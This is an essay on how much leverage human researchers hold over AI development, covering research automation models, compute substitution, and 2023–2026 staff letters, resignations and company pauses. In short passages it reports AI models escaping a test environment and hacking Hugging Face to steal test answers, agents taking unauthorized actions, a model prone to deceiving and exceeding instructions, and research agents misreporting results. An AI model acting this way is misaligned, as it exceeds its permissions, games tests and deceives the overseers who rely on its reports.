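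A company also pays researchers to help it beat its rivals. If two companies are competing for customers worth $1 billion, a researcher who raises one company's chance of winning them by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to that company. The other company's chance falls by the same amount, and customers may get the technology on the same day whichever company wins.

Total staff costs are a better sign of how much companies depend on people. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) estimates that labor makes up 29 to 49% of frontier laboratories' total costs. A general pay rise would therefore be expensive, but companies can afford enormous offers to a few dozen people, which makes it easy for them to tempt individual refusers back.

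Axios reports that, besides money, top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern that some new recruits join Anthropic for the money and not the mission. Large fortunes could make refusing to work harder or easier, since people who have yet to receive some of their shares have more to lose by quitting, while those who are already rich can afford to leave. Some researchers feel pressed to earn what they can now, because they expect AI systems to take over more of their work and end their bargaining power.

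## What automated research does to the power of human researchers

If AI systems do more of the work of AI research, a walkout by human researchers may no longer slow progress. Whether it would depends partly on how well AI labor can replace human labor, since a company short of researchers could then run more copies of a model instead. It also depends on how well research labor, human or AI, can replace computing power, so that a company with better researchers needs fewer chips to make the same discovery.

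Whether AI can replace human researchers and whether better research can make up for a shortage of chips are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. If AI could do everything a human researcher does, every human could leave and development would continue at whatever pace the chips allowed, even if better research could not make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments. If AI could do only part of the job, the people doing the rest could hold up even a company with unlimited chips.

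### How much of the research AI already does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could have without it.

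Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other half of each project would take as long as before. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work was less of a bottleneck than that, or that much of the new code does things nobody would otherwise have bothered with. As an example of the latter, Anthropic says that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

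When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticized the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

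The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

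### Can AI choose the experiments?

Anthropic thinks its staff still have an advantage in judgment, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach. To test this, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

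Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and a way to score their progress. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

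*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment separately from coding skill. A person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent always wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt could use one advanced chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

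The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, doubling took 14 months. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

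These tasks are easier to automate than most research because each comes with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck because they first measured how much results varied between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

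TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the hardest part to automate. Studies cited in *rTaste* (2026) report that research agents often fail to complete experiments, describe results that don't match their code, and misjudge when they have enough evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) still rated its Mythos 5.1 model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) found the next version, Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

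### A walkout by 30% of the researchers

A simple model shows how automation changes the effect of a walkout. Suppose every research project has a part that only humans can do, such as choosing a direction and judging the results, and a part that machines do. Let H be the amount of human labor and M the amount of machine labor. Let a be the weight of the human-only tasks, which is the share of a project's time they take when H and M are both 1. The human part then takes a/H and the machine part takes (1 − a)/M. Output is the number of projects finished in a given time:

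output = 1 / (a/H + (1 − a)/M)

With a at 0.5 and both kinds of labor at 1, output is 1. If 30% of the researchers leave, H falls to 0.7 and the human part of the project takes 0.71 units of time instead of 0.5. The whole project then takes 1.21 units, so output falls to 0.82, a loss of 17.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column shows how long the walkout would delay a project that would take a full staff one year under the values in the top row.

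| Weight of human-only tasks (a) | Machine labor (M) | Output before | Output after | Fall in output | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 17.6% | 78 days |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 28.0% | 78 days |
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.90 | 6.01 | 12.9% | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 100 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 26.5% | 8 days |
| 0.005 | 100 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 12.5% | Less than a day |

With ten times as much machine labor, the same walkout reduces output by 28% instead of 17.6%. The machines finish their part quickly, so the human part takes up most of the project, and any shortage of people delays nearly all of it. More machine labor therefore makes the remaining humans more critical at first.

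The loss falls to 12.9% when the weight of human-only tasks drops to 0.05. Even after losing 30% of its researchers, the company then produces more than three times as much as the company in the second row did with a full staff. If machine labor grows another tenfold while the human-only tasks stay the same, the loss rises back to 26.5%. With unlimited machine labor it would approach 30%, however small the weight of the human-only tasks, so researchers lose this power only as those tasks disappear.

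Automated research never increases the number of days by which human researchers can delay the project. The walkout causes a 78-day delay in both of the first two rows because faster machines don't change how long the human part takes. Those 78 days are a larger fraction of the project when machines shorten it. When the human-only weight falls to 0.05, the delay shrinks to 8 days.

These weights are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much of AI research only humans can do, and knowing how much AI has sped up research would not be enough to work it out. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, it has raised output to about 1.8 times the old level, much as in the second row. But a human-only weight of 0.1 and only twice as much machine labor would give the same speed-up, and a 30% walkout would then reduce output by 7% instead of 28%.

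### When a few loyal staff could be enough

The walkout model assumes that researchers spend all their time on human-only tasks. In practice, many also do work that a machine could do, and a company that lost staff could move those who stayed onto the human-only tasks. Suppose 1,000 researchers each spend half their time on such tasks, the equivalent of 500 working on them full-time. If 300 leave and the other 700 hand the rest of their work to AI, the company has the equivalent of 700 full-time researchers on human-only tasks, 200 more than before.

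Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The company assigns people and AI to the tasks where they add most. Let L be human labor and X be AI labor, measured in the same units, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When α is below X / (L + X), the human-only tasks hold research back. However much AI labor the company adds, its output cannot exceed this ceiling:

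L × (1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. At that value, the ceiling on research output is about six times what humans could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. In both cases the ceiling is proportional to the amount of human labor, L, so a company near the ceiling would lose almost 30% of its output if 30% of its researchers left.

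When the share of tasks AI can do (α) is above AI's share of total labor, X / (L + X), the company has more people than the human-only tasks need, and output is L + X, the sum of human and AI labor. If AI supplies nine times as much labor as humans and can do 95% of the tasks, a 30% walkout cuts output by only 3%. Just over half of the researchers could leave before the human-only tasks ran short of people.

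This assumes all researchers are equally capable, but good judgment is probably much rarer than good coding. At Anthropic, the most senior people already decide which problems are worth working on, so managers and project leaders could do much of the human-only work. DeepSeek listed just 18 core contributors to its R1 model. If a group that size did all the human-only work, most other researchers could leave without slowing progress much, but losing the small group could be serious. Its members are also probably the hardest to recruit for a walkout, since they already have the most say over what the company does.

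People still do some tasks only because the company wants a person to do them. OpenAI says that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but a manager could make those decisions without being an exceptional researcher. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, even though an automated reviewer also reads proposed changes. If many human reviewers left, the company could accept the delay or maintain its pace by relying on the automated reviewer alone, which would remove a safeguard.

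Automation could also make experienced researchers harder to replace. The Information reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown would choose the GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, and that human internships at the company are likely to be scarce. If companies train fewer beginners, fewer people will learn the tacit skills of senior researchers. Those who already have these skills would then have more leverage, as long as AI can't do their work.

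### How quickly human-only tasks might disappear

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is taking over tasks that only humans could do and raising the ceiling on research output. The estimate uses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli also assumes that task lengths follow a particular statistical distribution.

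Tadepalli examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, which would be a "software-driven intelligence explosion." For that to happen, each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to more than double both the ceiling and the amount of AI labor that existing chips can supply. The estimated return is 3.45 for the ceiling, well above the required 1, but only 1.07 for AI labor. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

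AI labor has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. In those simulations, long-run output depends almost entirely on the supply of AI labor, so a walkout by humans has little effect on it. If the ceiling has the lower return, a 30% walkout eventually reduces output by nearly 30%. The estimates suggest that human researchers will probably lose most of their power over the pace of AI development if these trends continue. But the time horizon is measured on software and research tasks that people have already defined, so it may be of little use for predicting how soon AI will be able to choose the problems.

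In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, and that each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

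Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If staff had become four times as productive over that period, the productivity gain would be about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Even that is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey, is very likely too high. They also think the productivity gain per point is rising, so AI progress might cross the threshold soon.

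AI is expected to be better at some parts of research than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". Progress would accelerate while AI improved the parts it is good at, such as making code run faster, and then slow when the remaining parts became the bottleneck. A walkout by the people who do those remaining parts would do the most damage then.

Both papers examine whether progress could accelerate without additional human researchers, not whether it could continue if the current ones walked out. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts also disagree about where current trends lead. Some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

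### Can research labor replace computing power?

Human and AI researchers both need chips to test their ideas. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, relate AI research output Y to computing power K and the number of researchers L, with A standing for productivity:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

An exponent of 0.8 means that losing 1% of researchers reduces output by about 0.8%. A 30% walkout would reduce output by about 25%, since 0.7^0.8 ≈ 0.75.

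Douglas and Verstyuk based the 0.8 on the share of value added that American research and development organizations spend on staff, not on measurements of what happened when the number of researchers changed. In standard theory, an organization that spends efficiently spends a share on each input equal to that input's exponent. The formula fits the long-run growth of papers and patents reasonably well. Computing power doubled about every two years, which with an exponent of 0.2 should double output about every ten years, and output did grow at about that rate. But performance on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, perhaps because AI's share of all computing was growing.

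Frontier AI companies spend a much larger share of their money on chips than a typical research organization does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labor has an exponent of one third in the production function, a 30% walkout would reduce output by about 11%. This kind of function assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so it can't be used to test whether labor and computing power are substitutes or complements.

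Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheap relative to wages and companies respond by using much more of it per employee, the two are good substitutes. In the simpler of their two models:

ln(research computing / employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing)

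This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes. The other model accounts for the growing size of frontier models, since an experiment that was informative for a small model may reveal little about a large one. It divides a company's research computing by the computing used to train its models to get the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. Each such experiment has become more expensive over time, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labor would be near-perfect complements.

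To see what this range means for a walkout, suppose that labor makes up 40% of research costs, 30% of that labor leaves, and neither labor nor computing was in surplus beforehand. Output is then (0.4h^ρ + 0.6k^ρ)^(1/ρ), where h and k are the amounts of labor and computing relative to their starting levels and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output | Extra computing needed to make up the loss |
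|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 12.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 27% |
| 0 | 30% | No amount is enough |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose stock grew at that rate would add 22% in about two months. If chips are strong substitutes for researchers, a walkout by nearly a third of the researchers would put the company about two months behind. Buying more chips would not help if the two are perfect complements.

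The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. In the model that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use 90% and final training runs 10%. A constant ratio of nine to one instead of one to three would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

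Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment is more direct evidence that good judgment can save computing power, since the best model reached the experts' scores with less than half the chip time. But every task ran on a single chip. The Claude agents' safety result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so researchers may still need large experiments to find out whether a promising idea works at scale.

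### Why computing power may outlast labor as a constraint

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that replaces human researchers with them needs more computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chips that are running agents are not available for experiments. Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors without human help, the pace of AI development would depend on how much computing power was available and on discoveries that use it more efficiently.

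Chips may already limit some research more than people do. Suppose a company's researchers come up with 100 ideas worth testing each month, but its chips can test only 40. If 30% of the researchers leave and the rest produce 70 ideas, the company can still test 40 a month, though it might lose some of the best ideas. Weapon designers likewise have less leverage when fissile material is scarce.

A refusal to work on one model may also free its chips for another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. This shift followed security restrictions rather than a walkout, but researchers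 who refused to work on a single model could expect much the same result.

The supply of chips is growing quickly, so computing power may not hold research back for long if companies can keep paying for it and find enough electricity and places to build data centers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies can replace researchers with other people or with AI, but they cannot use more AI labor to replace a data center they were unable to build.

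## Letters, resignations and threats to leave at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

As long as AI companies need human researchers, those researchers can threaten to leave. Almost all of OpenAI's staff did so in November 2023, though their aim was to bring back their chief executive, not to slow AI. In 2026, a much smaller share of staff at several companies called for ways to slow AI development, and a few resigned over its dangers. Their employers later changed some policies and delayed or scrapped some work. Staff clearly influenced one of these decisions, but there is little evidence that they influenced others.

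### The threat to move to Microsoft

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". Three days later, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Everything PR News counts 770 signers out of about 800 employees, but most reports at the time counted a little over 700 out of 770. The day after the letter, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and only one of its members kept a seat.

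Investors and Microsoft also pressed the board, but the staff probably mattered most. *OpenAI’s Employees Saved Sam Altman & Secured His Return Says Report* (Zafar) summarizes a New York Times account in which employees' support for Altman threatened to bring down the company. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people at once, because almost nobody would have been left to train the newcomers.

The board had good reason to believe the threat. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to use its models and had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there and probably kept most of their pay. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since OpenAI had been planning a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

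If the staff had carried out the threat, they would have built much the same models for a different employer, perhaps after a delay of a few months. A threat to stop building frontier AI altogether would be much harder to organize, because no rich company would be waiting to hire the people who carried it out.

### From scattered resignations to a joint statement

Experts quoted in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) warned that OpenAI might lose talent even with Altman back. Several safety researchers left in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control future superhuman AI, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

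In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its introduction of ads in ChatGPT. The two gave different reasons, so their employers never faced a common demand.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

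The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces their successors, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they made no promises about their own work.

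On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total reached 1,224 the next day and passed 1,300 by September. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that compares signers on the evening of July 28 with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed |
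|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because both the headcounts and the list of signers include many people who do no research, and the last row counts signers from anywhere in Google. Across the three companies, about 4% of staff signed. If all the signers had stopped work, and replacements had been as scarce as in the top row of the first section's table, employment would have fallen by about 3.5%. The loss of output could have been larger because, according to Mowshowitz, leading researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

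### A petition that the bosses signed

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several of its other co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the statement within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

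"Pacing the Frontier" asked for something that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were already willing to support, whereas Google's employees had addressed their 2018 letter to a chief executive who disagreed with them. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. The statement is therefore good evidence of widespread concern, including among senior staff, but poor evidence that employees forced their employers to change course.

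Critics quickly accused the companies of seeking rules that would benefit themselves and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief lists another complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop on its own. The signers reply that a company that stops alone falls behind. SpaceXAI, which was barely represented among the signers, almost caught up with the leaders the next month. But the signers did not pledge to stop work if enough people at other companies pledged the same, though they could have.

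Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures, since it let people with very different views sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Gao's colleague Geoff Penington wrote about once wishing that big improvements in training were easier to find, but added, "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

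### Coxon, Benton and the colleagues who stayed

On September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed the July statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful.

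Two safety leaders who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Because both men knew Anthropic's current work and risked its displeasure by speaking, their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

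Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and explained why after Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who felt trapped between quitting, which would let "other, less conscientious people take their place", and staying, which might mean taking part in enormous harm. Their concern about who would replace them is the replaceability argument.

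Benton was moving to METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and wanted companies to disclose more about their progress and accept independent checks. Unlike Coxon, Benton had worked on safety, so the departure took labor away from safety work rather than from making models more capable. The move may have been worthwhile if an outside evaluator can bring about more change than a single member of a company's safety team.

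Public attention grew. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety, and Time put the subject on its cover. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) names both the resignation and the Hugging Face hack as events that had captured attention. Without the hack, or without colleagues willing to confirm the warning, the resignation might have faded from view as quickly as earlier ones. Joseph Rotblat had neither advantage when he left Los Alamos, and he had to keep his reasons secret.

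### A canceled donation and a shift on state laws

Staff had their clearest influence on a political donation. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticized the support as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

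*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a June message in which Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, draws on leaked internal messages and credits staff with the reversal. Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reports that Brockman feared losing talent to Anthropic.

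This is strong evidence because it includes the decision-maker's own words to the people who had objected, but it does not prove that staff pressure was the only cause. The super PAC had expected the money by the end of March, and it had not arrived. In May, Brockman had said that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending. A group of employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, but this came after Brockman's message and so cannot have caused the reversal. The reversal did not leave Leading the Future short of money, since it had raised $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

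OpenAI also became more supportive of state regulation. It backed an Illinois bill that would require more transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that they had helped push the company toward these positions. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company's policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing.

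Each side has a reason to favor its own version, since employees would like credit for the change and a company would rather not admit that its staff pushed it into one. There were also other pressures to change, because public hostility to AI was growing and companies that expected regulation wanted to influence it. Employees probably helped, but without internal records like Brockman's message, nobody can say whether OpenAI would have opposed the bills if employees had kept quiet.

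Companies have a reason to listen to researchers who have not threatened to leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

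Amodei has an interest in this account because it supports Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving rivals a false impression of what recruits want. The effect could still be real, in which case researchers can influence several companies' policies by choosing among them, without withdrawing labor from frontier AI.

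### Pauses, a scrapped model and a late training run

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026. Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", and Nolan calls them partly a response to it. The companies gave a different explanation, with Altman saying that the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause. The day after "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Mowshowitz mentioned a recent podcast in which Altman described a partial halt, so OpenAI had probably paused before it was published. OpenAI's safety policy also commits it to pause development if a model crosses a "critical" risk threshold, and several outside experts thought the hack might have crossed it.

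Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links Anthropic's temporary halt to unauthorized actions by its AI agents. Staff may have made the pauses longer or easier to announce, but there is only weak evidence that staff caused them.

The pauses did not stop frontier development either. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models. On August 28, a month after 350 of its employees signed the statement, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

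In late September, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

Jain had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but there is no sign that Jain or anyone else threatened to leave over the release. The test results are enough to explain the decision. Employees who run safety tests can hold up a product by doing their jobs well, if executives act on what they find. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) objects that a private company should not have the final say, since customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models and rivals might be less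 cautious. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of the work behind the lost release.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

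The announcement came twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, complaining that Anthropic was racing. Within days of the resignation, Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Amodei had signed the July statement well before Coxon left, and attributed the change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

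Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety, so public criticism from its own safety leaders must have been uncomfortable, and it very likely played a part in the decision. This is an inference from timing and plausibility, because nobody has published a message in which Anthropic's leaders give staff pressure as a reason.

The signers had addressed their request to the US government, which did less. By late November it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and agreed to a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. Neither gives anyone a way to slow AI development, and no published evidence links either to the signers.

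### Dismissals and complaints from Washington

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the firings as a limit on dissent, but they could also have been an ordinary security matter. Either way, employees now know that they may lose their jobs if they share internal documents to support a warning. Curi reports that the industry's best researchers have unusual freedom to criticize their employers online because they are so hard to replace. Less sought-after colleagues cannot count on the same treatment.

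Officials in Washington complained that AI companies sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it. One person close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An executive who cannot promise that the staff will accept an agreement is a less useful negotiating partner. That gives researchers a kind of veto, but it may also lead officials to impose rules without consulting the company.

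### Did any departure slow a model?

No available evidence shows that a protest resignation delayed an AI model. The effect of one departure would be far too small to detect. If Coxon contributed as much as the average person in Anthropic's LinkedIn headcount and nobody took over the work, a year of the company's progress would take about an hour and a half longer. If Coxon contributed as much as 100 average employees, the delay would still be less than a week.

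Even Anthropic's six-week postponement would barely show up in public tests. At the recent pace of frontier progress, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, half the width of the uncertainty range for the score of OpenAI's o3 model. The eventual delay could be shorter if Anthropic uses the time to prepare a better training run, or longer if the employees who moved to safety projects stay there.

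Anthropic withdrew far more labor from frontier work by reassigning more than 100 people than Coxon did by leaving. It also controls the chips and can decide when a training run begins. If the public warnings by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks helped persuade Amodei to wait, they slowed a model by changing the company's policy. Hubinger and Marks gave their warnings without resigning.

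## Quit, stay or organize: proposals for using researchers' power for safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why, while Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks gave similar warnings but kept their jobs. In the fall of 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued about whether worried researchers should quit or stay. Others proposed that researchers stop work together or form unions. Some of these plans work only if researchers are hard to replace, while others could work even if companies replaced them immediately.

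### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and trained many of the people who now use it. On October 8, 2026, he addressed an open letter to them, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. Bengio admits that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and says he changed course only after ChatGPT came out. He doesn't condemn people who stay, and grants that they have information and resources outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside a company does too little to slow the AI race, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of shipping the next model.

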